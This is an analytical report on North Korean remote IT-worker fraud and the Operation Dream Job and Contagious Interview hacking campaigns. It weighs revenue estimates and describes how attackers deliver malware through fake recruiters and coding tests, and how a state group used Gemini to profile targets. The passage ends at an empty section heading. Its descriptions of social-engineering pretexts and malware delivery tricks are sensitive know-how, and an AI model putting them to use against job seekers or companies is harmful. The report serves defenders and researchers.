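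Two to four employers a year is plausible, because IT workers often hold several jobs at once and lose them within months. The cell that Nisos studied received at least 76 offers for 22 operatives in about ten months, or roughly four per operative per year. If every offer had led to a job worth $55,000, and all North Korean IT workers did equally well, they would earn between $370 million and $700 million. That is probably too high, because some offers never become jobs, and researchers are more likely to notice a cell that sends 167,000 applications, as this one did, than one that sends a few hundred.

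An average of five to nine employers a year is much harder to believe, because some IT workers are beginners and others do cheap freelance work. The team of 15 near Dandong usually charges $5,000 to build a gambling website and $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain it, and four people share the work.

There are ways to defend the $800 million figure. The MSMT calls its headcount conservative, and in 2023 the UN panel estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 IT workers were abroad. With 7,000 workers, $800 million would be about $114,000 each. IT workers who subcontract their work can also hold more jobs. A few high earners would raise the total too. The MSMT thinks such workers can make $100,000 a month, so 100 of them would bring in $120 million a year. However, the MSMT has not published how many workers earn that much.

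Roger Grimes, of the security training company KnowBe4, told Gerut that companies around the world probably have between 1,000 and 10,000 fake employees. If each job paid $125,000 a year, the MSMT's revenue range would require between 2,800 and 6,400 full-time jobs at any one time. Those numbers fall within Grimes's range, but his range is too wide to be much of a check on the MSMT's estimate. Even if all 6,400 jobs were in the United States, they would be about one in 940 of the country's 6 million technology jobs.

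### Okta's count of interviews

Okta researchers Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, tracked over 130 identities used by IT workers and facilitators and linked them to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies, in data that runs to mid-2025. They think at most 10 percent of the candidates went on to a further interview, but they are less confident in this estimate because they can see less of what happens after the first interview.

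The average identity in Okta's data therefore had about 50 first interviews at 38 companies, and at most five of these led to another round. The most successful identities had hundreds of interviews each. Operatives in the cell that Nisos studied had nearly 1,000 each in ten months. That figure is probably higher because Nisos counted every interview it could see in one very active cell, whereas Okta counted only first interviews and grouped them by identity, and one operative can use many identities.

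A later Okta post citing the same research gives the number of companies as 500, which is almost certainly missing a zero. The original study gives over 5,000 in its text and mentions "thousands of targeted companies" in a heading.

We cannot tell from the study how many IT workers there are. Okta thinks the most successful interviewees often act as brokers, winning jobs and then passing them to other operatives. Conversely, Grimes told Gerut about a company that thought it had hired three people but had actually hired one North Korean man, who used variations of the same photograph.

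The study does not give a number of hires either, although Conant and Tilley saw signs that IT workers had started work at several companies. Okta later confirmed that one persona, which it calls EM, had found a job, because the new employer welcomed him on LinkedIn with an obviously AI-generated photograph.

Even if every follow-up interview had led to a job, the total would be about 650 jobs, worth about $36 million at $55,000 each. Conant and Tilley write that IT workers have earned "tens of millions of dollars" for the regime. That is far below the government estimates and closer to what the two court cases document.

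The study is more useful for showing where IT workers apply. About 73 percent of the roles were at American companies, and half of the organisations were outside the technology sector, in fields such as finance and healthcare. There were fewer interviews during Western holidays, when companies hire less. Conant and Tilley suggest that the mix of industries may reflect where remote engineering jobs are available, including the growing number at AI companies, but they cannot rule out deliberate targeting.

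Okta says its data probably over-represents American companies. It also withholds part of its method so that the operatives do not learn how it found them. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how many of the 130 identities really belong to North Koreans.

### CrowdStrike's count of incidents

The security company CrowdStrike counts incidents instead of people or dollars. Its best-known figure is over 320 incidents in a year involving Famous Chollima, its name for both IT workers and the hackers behind Contagious Interview. Gerut quotes CrowdStrike's figure of a 220 percent rise in intrusions over 12 months. If both figures cover the same kind of incident and the same period, there were about 100 incidents the year before.

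At $55,000 per employer, the MSMT's revenue range would mean that IT workers had between 6,400 and 14,500 employers in 2024. CrowdStrike's 320 incidents would be 2 to 5 percent of those, a believable share for one large security company. This adds little support to the MSMT's range, though, because a company can see a small share of almost any total.

CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Famous Chollima's activity had doubled in a year and that North Korean incidents overall had risen by 130 percent.

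In its report on the technology sector, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed 47 percent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against technology companies to Famous Chollima. In these operations, a person works directly inside a system instead of relying on automated malware. The figure is the report's most quoted and is easy to misread. NDTV reported it as nearly half of all state-backed intrusions into the sector between April 2025 and May 2026.

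However, in the press release for the same report, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58 percent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies to groups linked to China. The two shares add up to 105 percent, so CrowdStrike must be counting different things. An IT worker logs in and types every working day, so a count of hands-on activity may include many IT workers who are only doing the work they were hired to do.

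### Why the counts may be too high or too low

Okta, CrowdStrike and KnowBe4 all sell protection against this kind of fraud. In its later post, Okta invites customers to ask their account managers for more ways to detect fake résumés. Companies in this position have little reason to leave out doubtful cases. Rising awareness can also make the scheme seem to grow faster than it does, because recruiters who know what to look for will report more suspicious applicants even if the number of North Korean applicants stays the same.

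Most companies that unknowingly hire North Koreans never say so publicly, so counts based on public cases are too low. Grimes estimates that he has spoken to executives from 50 to 75 such companies. Nike identified itself only in a letter to the judge before Chapman's sentencing.

Some engineers outside the scheme also deceive remote employers by secretly holding several full-time jobs at once, a practice known as overemployment. Conant and Tilley acknowledge that these engineers can resemble North Korean IT workers in their working methods, motives, deception and origins. Okta uses technical evidence, patterns of behaviour and reports from employers to tell them apart. The groups can also overlap. An investigator at Palo Alto Networks told Gerut that IT workers look for American helpers on a Reddit forum about overemployment.

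Tracing payments has not yet produced a better total. 38 North notes that the MSMT lists many ways IT workers move their pay but does not show how these connect into a network. The cases in the U.S. Treasury's press release involve far less than $800 million. In one, a Vietnamese businessman converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years, and only part of that came from IT workers. In another, the leader of a team in Laos arranged payments of just over $70,000.

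American tax records might give a better estimate, because employers report IT workers' wages under the identities the workers use. Officials could add up the income reported under identities that they already know IT workers have used. A young man whom Gerut calls David, for example, said he had found ten jobs in his name since 2021, none of which he had applied for. An investigator suspects David of helping the IT workers, which he denies, but the wages would appear in the tax records either way.

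## What do IT workers do with their access?

Almost every IT worker draws a salary, and most also end up with copies of company data. Extortion and cryptocurrency theft are much rarer, though one success can bring in more than years of wages. Only a few public cases suggest that an IT worker passed secrets or access to the North Korean state, and these cases are the hardest to interpret.

### Drawing a salary

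Kil-Nam Kang, a North Korean who manages a cell of IT workers, probably in Beijing, kept the cell's accounts in a private project on GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab's security team found the project in late 2025, and the company described it in February 2026. The cell earned $1.64 million between the start of 2022 and September 2025, against a target of $1.88 million. Each member other than Kang brought in about $14,000 a quarter from freelance and contract software work. That is under $5,000 a month, less than half the average the MSMT reports.

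Kang's files include more than 120 spreadsheets, presentations and documents that track each member's income. His performance reviews from 2020 also cover donations to typhoon relief, loyalty to party values, and whether members did their share of the laundry and haircuts. GitLab doesn't mention any target for how much data to steal. But the cell mostly built websites and mobile apps, so its clients may have had little worth stealing, and other cells may work differently.

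### Why a wage earner still leaks data

Even a team that only wants wages probably takes data from its clients. The FBI said in October 2026 that IT workers "almost always exfiltrate data", because most of them record their screens for their bosses. A recording on the worker's own computer captures whatever he opened that day, which might be source code, customer records or a password.

Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* reports that operatives recorded internal meetings at the companies that had hired them. A worker who records meetings does not have to copy any files, so security software that looks for large downloads may find nothing. He still has the recordings after the company fires him and gets its laptop back. His North Korean bosses may have them too, so even a worker who means no harm cannot promise that the data will go no further.

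Code can leak for similarly mundane reasons. GitLab also found a small team of North Korean developers who had created at least 135 personas and gained access to at least 48 private codebases. An operative who plays several people can easily submit work under the wrong name. To prevent this, the team built a tool that copied a client's codebase to a mirror. The operative submitted his work to the mirror, and the tool passed it on to the client under the right name. The mirror also gave the team its own copy of the client's code.

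GitLab took the 135 from a database the team accidentally uploaded in September 2024. The team worked much harder on its tools in the following months, so the later total may be far higher. The 48 comes from reports on the use of the mirroring tool. It counts codebases rather than companies, and one client may have had several.

Estimates of how often IT workers take data differ widely. CrowdStrike found data theft in half of the cases it reviewed in 2024, while Conant and Tilley say only that it happens in some cases. The FBI says it "almost always" happens, but this is a judgement rather than a published count. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as theft. An investigator who searches the employer's laptop for copied files would miss a recording on a computer in China. CrowdStrike's figure may be closer to the rate of deliberate theft, but an employer that finds it has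 hired one of these workers should assume that some data has left the company.

Some of the stolen data may help create new personas. GitLab describes one operative who earned his money from contract work under at least 21 identities. He also had personnel files, including identity document numbers, on almost 8,000 employees of a large American hospitality company. GitLab could not find the files circulating elsewhere, so it thinks he either broke into a system or bought them in a one-off sale.

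### Extortion

The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) warned that after a company discovers them, some IT workers hold its data and code hostage until it pays. In some instances they have published the code. Some had copied whole code repositories to their own profiles or personal cloud accounts. The FBI accepts that ordinary developers often do this too, so the copying alone does not prove that a developer is a North Korean IT worker.

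The same notice warns that IT workers could steal passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. A worker could use these to open the company's systems from another computer, even after the company took back its laptop.

The best-documented extortion cases come from the indictment of 14 North Koreans in December 2024. The Record reports that several IT workers successfully extorted their employers by threatening to leak source code and other information unless they received a one-time payment. According to prosecutors, when one employer refused to pay, a conspirator published its proprietary information, and the company suffered hundreds of thousands of dollars in damages.

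Nobody has published a reliable rate for extortion. Sophos' *NICKEL TAPESTRY expands fraudulent worker operations* describes it as a secondary source of revenue, with several reported attempts in 2024, and says the threat is greatest after a company dismisses the worker. A worker who threatens his employer while still employed loses his salary and probably his persona, so he has good reason to wait until he has lost them anyway.

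There have surely been more extortion cases than are publicly known, since a company that pays to keep its code private is unlikely to announce the payment. Extortion continued after the first warning. In October 2026 the FBI still listed it among IT workers' activities and said they had threatened physical violence when demanding payment.

### Stealing cryptocurrency

An IT worker at a cryptocurrency company may be able to steal directly from the employer. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four North Koreans over thefts worth about $915,000 from two companies. The men had travelled to the United Arab Emirates on North Korean documents and worked there as a team.

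In about December 2020, Kim Kwang Jin used a stolen identity to get a job at a blockchain research and development company in Atlanta. About five months later, Jong Pong Ju, calling himself Bryan Cho, joined a Serbian company that dealt in virtual tokens. The company also hired another member of the team, "Peter Xiao", on Jong's recommendation.

Kim and Jong gained their employers' trust and received projects that gave them access to company funds. In February 2022, Jong sent about $175,000 to an address he controlled. In March, Kim took about $740,000 by altering the source code of two of his employer's smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. The team then sent the money through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and moved it to accounts opened with fake Malaysian documents.

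One sentence in the Justice Department's announcement seems to attribute the whole loss to the Atlanta company, but the detailed account divides it between the two companies. All four men were still at large when the department announced the charges, so no court had tested the allegations.

Kim had worked for the Atlanta company for about 15 months. At $125,000 a year, he would have needed almost six years to earn what he allegedly took in March 2022. An IT worker under pressure to meet a quota can therefore gain a lot by stealing, even if he loses a good job, when that job gives him control of money.

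Most software jobs don't give workers access to cryptocurrency they could steal, so this kind of theft is probably rare, but it can still make up a large share of the total losses. CSIS says that IT workers in developer jobs at cryptocurrency companies have directly stolen hundreds of millions of dollars. Four thefts the size of the $62.5 million Munchables case would be enough to reach $200 million, but it would take more than 200 pairs of thefts like those in Atlanta and Serbia.

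### What a new account can open

Kim needed more than a year to get near his employer's money, but some companies leave valuable files open to anyone with a login. The security company Material Security followed suspected North Korean personas through the hiring processes of organisations it monitors. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 2,429 personas made contact over a year, 1,100 got at least as far as an interview, and 27 reached onboarding, or about one in 90 of those who made contact.

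In the most recent 30 days, personas reached onboarding at four companies. Material Security listed the sensitive files at each one and checked how widely that company shared them.

| Company | Sensitive files | Who could open them |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 15 million source-code files; 130,000 files with bank or routing numbers | Almost nobody except their owners |
| Second | About 400,000 files with Social Security numbers; 345,000 with bank or routing numbers | Any account in the company, or anyone with a link, could open 68 percent of the Social Security files and 71 percent of the bank files |
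| Third | About 14 million source-code files | Anyone with the web address could open roughly 1,900 |
| Fourth | About 1.5 million source-code files; files with private cryptographic keys; financial and credit-card files | People other than the owners could open 21 percent of the financial files and 17 percent of the credit-card files |

On the first day, a new employee at the second company could have opened more than 250,000 files containing Social Security numbers without any hacking skill, while the same employee at the first company could have opened almost nothing. A programmer at the first company would still have needed access to some source code to do the job, so restricting file sharing limits the loss but does not prevent it.

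Material Security measured what the personas might have accessed, but not what they took. Its definition of onboarding includes offer letters and background checks, so some of the 27 may never have received an account. They are also only suspected of being North Korean.

### Secrets and access for the state

The best-documented theft of military information by this route was from a defence contractor in California that develops AI-powered equipment. According to the Justice Department's June 2025 charges against the Wang network, an overseas member of the conspiracy used the contractor's laptop to access its files without authorisation between about 19 January and 2 April 2024. The stolen data included information marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology.

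According to HR Dive, one of the network's American facilitators was on active military duty and had a Secret security clearance. This is not evidence that he passed on classified material.

The California case is strong evidence that an IT worker's job can expose military technology, but weaker evidence that North Korea set out to get it. A network that places people at more than 100 companies may place one at a defence contractor by chance. In its announcement, the Justice Department does not say whether the person who took the files passed them to anyone else.

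An IT worker can also gain access to companies that never hired him. GitLab describes an operative in central Moscow who joined a small American technology agency in mid-2025 and then worked for five other organisations through it. He had privileged access to the servers that hosted the agency's clients' websites, and possibly to an executive's Slack account. State hackers would find this access useful, but GitLab does not report that he shared it with any.

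The security training company KnowBe4 hired a suspected North Korean in 2024 and soon noticed odd activity on his workstation. SC Media UK's *The Evolution of North Korea* reports that he was downloading malware and running unauthorised software. If he only wanted a salary, he had little reason to take that risk so early. He may have been preparing a break-in for someone else, or looking for passwords to use himself.

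### Payroll fraud or espionage?

Researchers disagree about whether this is mainly wage fraud or whether North Korea is also keeping insiders available for espionage. Sophos considers salaries the main aim. In ITPro's *North Korean insider attacks are skyrocketing*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says the motive appears to be mostly money, though half the cases involved data that could help in later attacks.

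Sekoia and Kudelski Security's *Beyond Lazarus* gives the two aims more equal weight, arguing that IT workers have a "dual function" of sending home their pay and using their access for further operations. CSIS goes further and says that the workers strategically infiltrate defence and government contractors, and that some groups leave backdoors, hidden ways to get back in later.

The way IT workers look for jobs fits the wage explanation better, because they seem to want as many salaries as they can get. They send applications in bulk, whereas a spy would normally pick a target. Half of the organisations in Okta's data were outside the technology sector. Of the 27 personas that reached onboarding in Material Security's study, 18 were also in a hiring process elsewhere. One was finishing the paperwork for one company while pursuing jobs at seven others.

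The case for espionage rests more on links between IT workers and hackers. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* connects Song Kum Hyok both to the RGB hacking group Andariel and to the forging of identities for IT workers. GitLab found an operative who was spreading malware while keeping documents for contract software work. These links make it easy for IT workers to hand their access to hackers, but they could also arise because people with the same skills move between jobs, or because a hacker wants extra income.

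Claims about who commands the IT workers are an unreliable guide to their purpose. In 2024, CrowdStrike tied Famous Chollima to the RGB and to "ongoing espionage", according to VentureBeat's *CrowdStrike 2024 report exposes North Korea's covert workforce in U.S. tech firms*. Two years later, four governments said the hackers CrowdStrike counts as part of Famous Chollima belonged to the 313 General Bureau instead.

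That bureau belongs to the department that oversees North Korea's missile programme, so an IT worker's own organisation may be able to use stolen military data without it passing through a hacking group. Ryugyong Technology, for example, placed IT workers at foreign companies while its staff had diagrams of missile guidance circuitry.

Wages are therefore the better explanation for why most IT workers apply, but this leaves open what their superiors might do with the access. The lack of public cases cannot rule out a reserve of insiders, because an unused login leaves no evidence of how someone plans to use it. It does count against the stronger claim that IT workers routinely give state hackers access. For a company that finds one of these workers on its staff, the motive matters less than it might seem, because screen recordings made to satisfy a payroll manager can later be useful to a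 spy.

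## How does Operation Dream Job single out individual engineers?

In Operation Dream Job, hackers get into a company through an engineer who already works there. Posing as recruiters, they may talk to the engineer for weeks before sending a file that looks like a job description but installs malware. This takes far more preparation per target than Contagious Interview, in which hackers send coding tests to large numbers of people.

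### Choosing and approaching the target

The fullest account of the approach is *Operation ‘Dream Job’* (2020) by ClearSky, an Israeli security company that investigated attacks on its customers. The report gave the campaign its name.

The hackers usually choose an employer first, such as a defence or aerospace company, and then study its employees. They may target very few of them. TechRadar's *North Korean Lazarus hackers are targeting nuclear workers* describes an attack on two people at the same nuclear-related organisation.

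Next the hackers create a recruiter to suit the target. Some are invented, and others are copies of real people. ClearSky found a fake LinkedIn profile that imitated a real Boeing recruiter's. The fake profile had a string of numbers in its web address, but that is a weak warning sign because many genuine members' profiles do too. The hackers connect the profile to people at the supposed employer and at the target's workplace, so the target sees familiar names. ClearSky says it can take weeks or months to build a convincing profile.

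Many targets are not looking for a new job, so the recruiter proposes a confidential process for a position that fits the target's background and urges them to read the full details before deciding. Someone quietly considering a job with a competitor is unlikely to ask a colleague whether the offer looks genuine. The secrecy also gives the recruiter an excuse to move the conversation to WhatsApp and personal email, where the employer's security software cannot check it. The hackers sometimes phone the target, though the wrong accent or phrase could give them away.

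The hackers want the target to open the file at work. They study the target's daily routine, then send a OneDrive or Dropbox link to the file when the target is likely to be at work. If the target opens it on a phone or a home network, the hackers may not reach the employer's systems. If the file won't open, they help the target open it. Once they know the file has run, they stop replying and delete the recruiter's profile.

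All this work depends on the target's cooperation and can be wasted if the target becomes suspicious, even briefly. ClearSky estimated that the group needed dozens of researchers and intelligence staff to keep the campaign running worldwide.

### What happens after the target opens the file

The target sees a normal job description, usually on the supposed employer's letterhead or with its branding. Meanwhile, a hidden program starts.

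The hackers have used several methods to start the malware. Some of the early files were Word documents containing macros, which are small programs stored inside a document. Others were PDFs that came with a modified version of a real open-source PDF reader, which displayed the document as the target expected while also running the malware.

Another method uses a program that Windows already trusts. Many programs load extra code from separate files, called libraries, when they start. The hackers put a malicious library where the trusted program looks for a genuine one, and the program loads it. Security software may then detect only a familiar program running.

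The first piece of malware is usually small. It collects information about the computer and the company's network, sets itself to restart after a reboot, and contacts a server for instructions. The hackers use the information to judge whether the computer is worth more effort. If it is, they install a remote access trojan, a program that lets them copy files and run commands from a distance. They may also look for an administrator's password, which could give them access to many other computers at the company.

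Security products can detect some of these trojans because the hackers use them so often. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that the hackers now run a series of smaller programs before the trojan itself. These keep the trojan encrypted on the disk and decrypt it only in the computer's memory, where a simple file scan will miss it.

### The first public reports

In 2020, ESET was the first of three security companies to describe the campaign within three months. In June, it reported attacks on aerospace and military companies in Europe and the Middle East between September and December 2019. According to ITPro's *Searching for a new job?*, the fake recruiters claimed to work for Collins Aerospace and General Dynamics. They sent a password-protected archive, so they knew a target was trying to open it when the target asked for the password.

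In July McAfee described Word documents that advertised jobs in the same industries and downloaded malware. In August ClearSky described people posing as recruiters from Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE who had approached targets in Israel, and argued that all three security companies had found parts of the same campaign.

ClearSky estimated that the hackers had infected several dozen companies and organisations in Israel and elsewhere since the start of 2020. An infected computer does not always lead to stolen secrets, but the estimate suggests that the approach worked fairly often against people in sensitive jobs.

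The hackers also tried to steal money. In one of the 2019 cases, they found unpaid invoices on an infected computer, set up an email address that resembled the victim company's, and asked for the invoices to be paid to them, but the attempt failed.

North Korean hackers had already used job interviews to rob banks. In early 2019 they posed as recruiters to get into Redbanc, which connects Chile's cash machines, and interviewed their targets over Skype in Spanish. ClearSky notes that Iranian hackers also run a large campaign with fake recruiters, so a false job offer alone doesn't show that North Korea is responsible. To identify the attackers, ClearSky and ESET rely more on similarities in the malware.

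### Befriending security researchers

In January 2021, Google reported that North Korean hackers had been getting to know security researchers, who look for flaws in software. The hackers proposed working with them instead of offering them jobs.

The hackers began by building a reputation. They published a blog about software flaws, which included guest posts by real researchers who did not know who ran it. They also had several Twitter accounts that shared the blog's articles and one another's posts. When viewers pointed out that a video of a supposedly successful attack was fake, the hackers used a second account to insist it was real.

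After making contact, the hackers asked some researchers to help them study a flaw, then sent them a programming project with hidden malware that ran when the researcher built the project. Other researchers' computers were infected after they visited the blog, even though their versions of Windows and Chrome were up to date. That suggests the hackers had a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, but Google could not confirm at the time how the infection worked.

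Microsoft attributed the operation to the group it now calls Diamond Sleet, which most analysts count as part of Lazarus. The hackers probably wanted flaws that the researchers had found but not yet published, because these can become new zero-days.

The targets were computer security experts, who knew more about malware than almost anyone else. But researchers in a small field often know each other only online and routinely exchange code with people they have never met, so a stranger with a plausible blog and a few apparent supporters can look like a colleague. Other small research communities, including those in AI, have similar habits.

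### European drone makers

Beginning in late March 2025, ESET saw attacks on three European companies that make military equipment or parts for it. They were a metal engineering company in southeastern Europe, and an aircraft parts manufacturer and a defence company in central Europe. ESET published its findings in October 2025 without naming the companies.

The hackers probably used their usual method of sending a generous job offer with a modified PDF reader to open it. ESET inferred this partly from the malware. According to The Record, ESET also saw emails with fake job offers, at least one of which mentioned drones.

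The main malware was ScoringMathTea, a remote access trojan that supports about 40 commands and gives the hackers full control of a computer. It first appeared in October 2022, in a fake job offer that used Airbus's name. ESET has since seen it in attacks on an Indian technology company, a Polish defence company, a British industrial automation company and an Italian aerospace company. The hackers have changed it only slightly in three years, even though they have more advanced tools. They mostly change the harmless-looking programs they hide it in, which seems to be enough to get past many defences.

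ESET thinks the hackers were at least partly after drone designs and manufacturing know-how. At least two of the three companies work on drones. One makes critical parts, and another reportedly designs software. One of the companies helps produce at least two drone models used in Ukraine, which North Korean soldiers may have encountered while fighting for Russia. It also helps supply advanced unmanned helicopters, which North Korea is trying to develop. The hackers also put the word "Drone" in the internal name of one of their malicious files.

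The file name would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits the attackers' choice of companies. North Korea is also reportedly building a factory to mass-produce drones, so it needs to know how to make them reliably as well as what they should look like. ESET notes that two existing North Korean drones closely resemble the American Global Hawk and Reaper. The resemblance is weaker evidence of hacking, because engineers could copy an aircraft's exterior from photographs.

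The hackers may instead have wanted to learn about Western weapons in use in Ukraine, whether or not North Korea could copy them. All three companies make types of equipment that European countries have sent there. The hackers could have had both aims, and ESET acknowledges that it can only guess which files they wanted. It is also unclear how much they got. ESET detected the attacks partly through its own security software, which can record attacks it has stopped, so a detection does not prove that a company lost its designs.

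### The 2026 zero-day and the fake Enveil sites

The hackers had much better tools in the next wave. Check Point Research (2026), part of an Israeli security company, described it on 11 August in *Shattering the Dream*. The targets included organisations working on surveillance sensors, drones and robotics. Check Point saw activity in France, Germany, Brazil and India.

The hackers infected people in two ways. In the first, the target downloaded an encrypted archive that contained a genuine PDF viewer and a malicious library. *North Korean Lazarus Group Uses Windows Zero-Day in Operation Dream Job* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the library displayed a Lockheed Martin job description while it loaded a small downloader called MISTPEN. The downloader exchanged files with the hackers through OneDrive, which many offices use every day, so its traffic was hard to notice.

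MISTPEN then helped the hackers exploit a zero-day in the part of Windows that handles network connections. The flaw allowed a program already on the computer to take complete control of it. With that control, the hackers could disable much of the monitoring that security software relies on. They also installed ForestTiger, another name for the ScoringMathTea malware that ESET had found at the drone makers.

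Even with the zero-day, the hackers still needed the fake recruiter, because the target had to open the file. The zero-day mainly helped them avoid detection afterwards, so installing Microsoft's fix does not fully protect someone who opens a malicious job description. The fix stops the hackers from taking complete control in this way, but they may still be able to read whatever that person can read.

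The hackers took care not to reveal the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Lazarus Used Post-Quantum Key Exchange to Deliver Zero-Day*, the malware first identified the computer and then agreed encryption keys with the hackers' server, using a method designed to resist quantum computers. The server sent the code that exploited the flaw only after both steps. An investigator who had only a recording of the network traffic would have had little chance of recovering that code. Check Point still found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft released a fix two weeks later. North Korean hackers had exploited another zero-day, in Chrome, in early 2022 as part of Operation Dream Job.

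The hackers' second, newer way of infecting people was a PDF viewer they had altered and named SecurityPDF. They offered it on at least three websites that imitated Enveil, a company that sells privacy technology, and the fake recruiter told the target to download it from one of them. The hackers had not breached Enveil, but its name sounded credible to people in the defence industry.

Some of the fake sites appeared at the top of search results, so a cautious target who ignored the recruiter's link and searched for the viewer or the company could still have reached one. The high ranking would also have made the site look more trustworthy.

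SecurityPDF checked every PDF for a hidden marker. If it found the marker, it unlocked malware inside the document and loaded a new backdoor, Troy, into the computer's memory. Troy has 17 commands, including ones to copy files and run other programs. Someone who found the site by chance and opened ordinary PDFs would probably not have received Troy, so the search rankings do not mean that the hackers infected many strangers. A security analyst who tested the viewer without one of the hackers' documents might have found nothing wrong.

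TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* suggests that the search rankings may be the biggest finding. Defence companies have been the main targets of Operation Dream Job since the first reports, but the article presents the focus on them as a change for Lazarus, which usually targets cryptocurrency and software developers. That may be true if the name Lazarus is used in its loosest sense.

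The name Troy comes from a folder that the programmers named in the malware. ESET had found a folder with the same name in a 2025 sample, along with the Korean word for "stable". This helps connect the two waves, although a forger could copy such a label. MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, also notes that North Korean units often share staff and malware, so different people may have carried out the two waves even if they used some of the same code.

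Check Point confirmed that the hackers had broken into several organisations, but not all of these were targets in their own right. The hackers used one compromised French organisation to send phishing messages to others, who were more likely to trust a message from a real organisation. They also sent their commands through at least 17 servers that they had hijacked using leaked passwords and a known software flaw. Counting every compromised organisation would therefore exaggerate how many engineers believed a fake job offer.

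### Using Gemini to research targets

The hackers have also begun to use AI to prepare their approaches. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how a North Korean group used Google's Gemini in late 2025. The group, which Google calls UNC2970, overlaps with Lazarus, and researchers associate it with Operation Dream Job.

UNC2970 used Gemini to gather public information and build profiles of valuable targets. The group searched for major defence and cybersecurity companies, and looked up particular technical jobs and their salaries. This information would help a fake recruiter decide whom to approach and make an attractive but believable offer. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets.

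An AI company will often struggle to recognise this kind of misuse, because real recruiters also need to know engineers' roles and salaries. The company can learn almost nothing about who a user is from a single question about a radar engineer's salary. Google acknowledges that the group's searches were hard to distinguish from ordinary professional research.

Research before the first message takes less time with Gemini. In 2020 ClearSky thought this campaign needed dozens of staff, and they must have spent much of their time reading about companies and people. If Gemini can do a day of that reading in minutes, the same staff can approach more engineers or prepare more carefully for each one.

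AI could also reduce the work of corresponding with a target. Google warns that language models can keep up a believable exchange over many messages and remove the language mistakes that used to make people suspicious. North Korean hackers wrote to an employee of an Israeli defence company in poor Hebrew in 2019, and ClearSky reproduced WhatsApp messages from 2020 that contained errors in English. However, Google reports only that UNC2970 used Gemini for research and planning, which is not evidence that the group uses a model to conduct its conversations.

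It is also unknown whether the research led to successful attacks. Google saw a different group, which it has not tied to any country, use Gemini to look for email accounts and send them phishing messages shortly afterward, but it describes no such sequence for UNC2970. By the end of 2025, Google had not seen any state-backed group gain a fundamentally new capability from AI, but models have improved considerably since then.

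Some parts of these attacks will not get as much easier. Better research on an engineer does not give hackers a Windows zero-day, and they still have to persuade the engineer to open a file on the right computer. But one of the main reasons hackers reserve this treatment for a few valuable targets is that studying each person takes time. If that time keeps falling, they could send personal, well-researched offers to many of the developers who now receive generic ones.

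## How do fake coding interviews infect developers in large numbers?

In the Contagious Interview campaign, hackers make malware part of a job application. Unlike in Operation Dream Job, the same fake vacancy and coding test can work on thousands of people. The campaign probably began in late 2022, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). By the first half of 2026, it was infecting more than 100 devices a day.

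### From the job advert to the stolen passwords

The hackers contact developers through social media, job boards and freelance marketplaces. They mostly look for web designers, software engineers and people who work with cryptocurrency, and they use the name of either a real company or an invented one. The security company Trend Micro, which calls the group Void Dokkaebi, found that the hackers had used fictitious companies to draw IT professionals in Ukraine, the United States and Germany into interviews.

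The candidate then gets a technical test. *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the supposed employer asks the candidate to download files from a code-hosting site and run them, either during the interview or as an assignment. The files look like an ordinary software project.

The malware may be in a ready-made package that the test project uses, rather than in the project itself. Most software relies partly on such packages, and a tool called npm downloads the ones a JavaScript project needs from a public registry. The hackers have put malicious packages in that registry. A candidate could therefore read every line of the test project, find nothing wrong, and still infect the computer by installing the packages it lists.

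Another method uses Visual Studio Code, a code editor that lets a project include tasks that start when someone opens its folder. The editor first asks whether the user trusts the folder. If the candidate agrees, malware called StoatWaffle starts automatically, perhaps before the candidate has begun the test.

Some candidates never get a coding test. Instead, they join a video interview, where something seems to be wrong with the call, and receive instructions for fixing it. Kang (2026) explains in *North Korean hackers* that the fix installs the malware. Koike, in *OtterCandy, malware used by WaterPlum*, treats this as a second campaign, ClickFake Interview, by the same group. The candidate doesn't need to do any programming, so the hackers could also use this method on managers or salespeople.

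After the first infection, the hackers typically install an infostealer, which searches the computer for valuable data and sends it to them, and a remote access trojan, which lets them get back in later. Together, these programs can collect saved passwords, keystrokes, screenshots, copies of passports and driving licences, and the private keys and recovery phrases that control cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with a wallet's recovery phrase can empty it from another computer, and no bank can reverse the payment.

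Naumaan and Rubio, who track North Korean hackers for the security company Proofpoint, say the hackers also usually target API tokens, which are strings of characters that a program uses instead of a password. Like a stolen session cookie, a stolen token may let a thief into an account without the password or the code sent to the owner's phone.

The hackers spread the servers that control their malware across many hosting providers, so one provider could shut down its share without disrupting the campaign much. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that the group was using 17 providers for two families of malware, and managing the servers through a VPN and from internet addresses in China.

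### Why developers run the code

Developers looking for work can hardly follow the usual workplace advice not to run programs sent by strangers. Many interviews include a practical test, which candidates normally start by downloading a stranger's project, installing the packages it needs and running it. Fake interviews deliver malware through the same steps.

Several familiar warning signs are missing too. The link leads to a genuine site such as GitHub, so checking the web address does not reveal the attack. Nobody asks for a password. The candidate is expecting the message and may have spent an hour talking to the person who sent it.

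If the job is real, a candidate who refuses to run the project or asks the interviewer to prove who they are may also lose their chance at it. The same pressure weakens the safeguard in the code editor, which asks whether the user trusts the folder. Parts of the editor stay disabled until the user agrees, and a candidate with a test to finish will probably agree.

An experienced developer could run the test on a separate or virtual machine, but this takes extra effort for every application. People often look for jobs on a personal computer that also holds their savings and passwords. If they later use the same computer for work, the hackers may reach their employer as well.

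### The September 2026 alert

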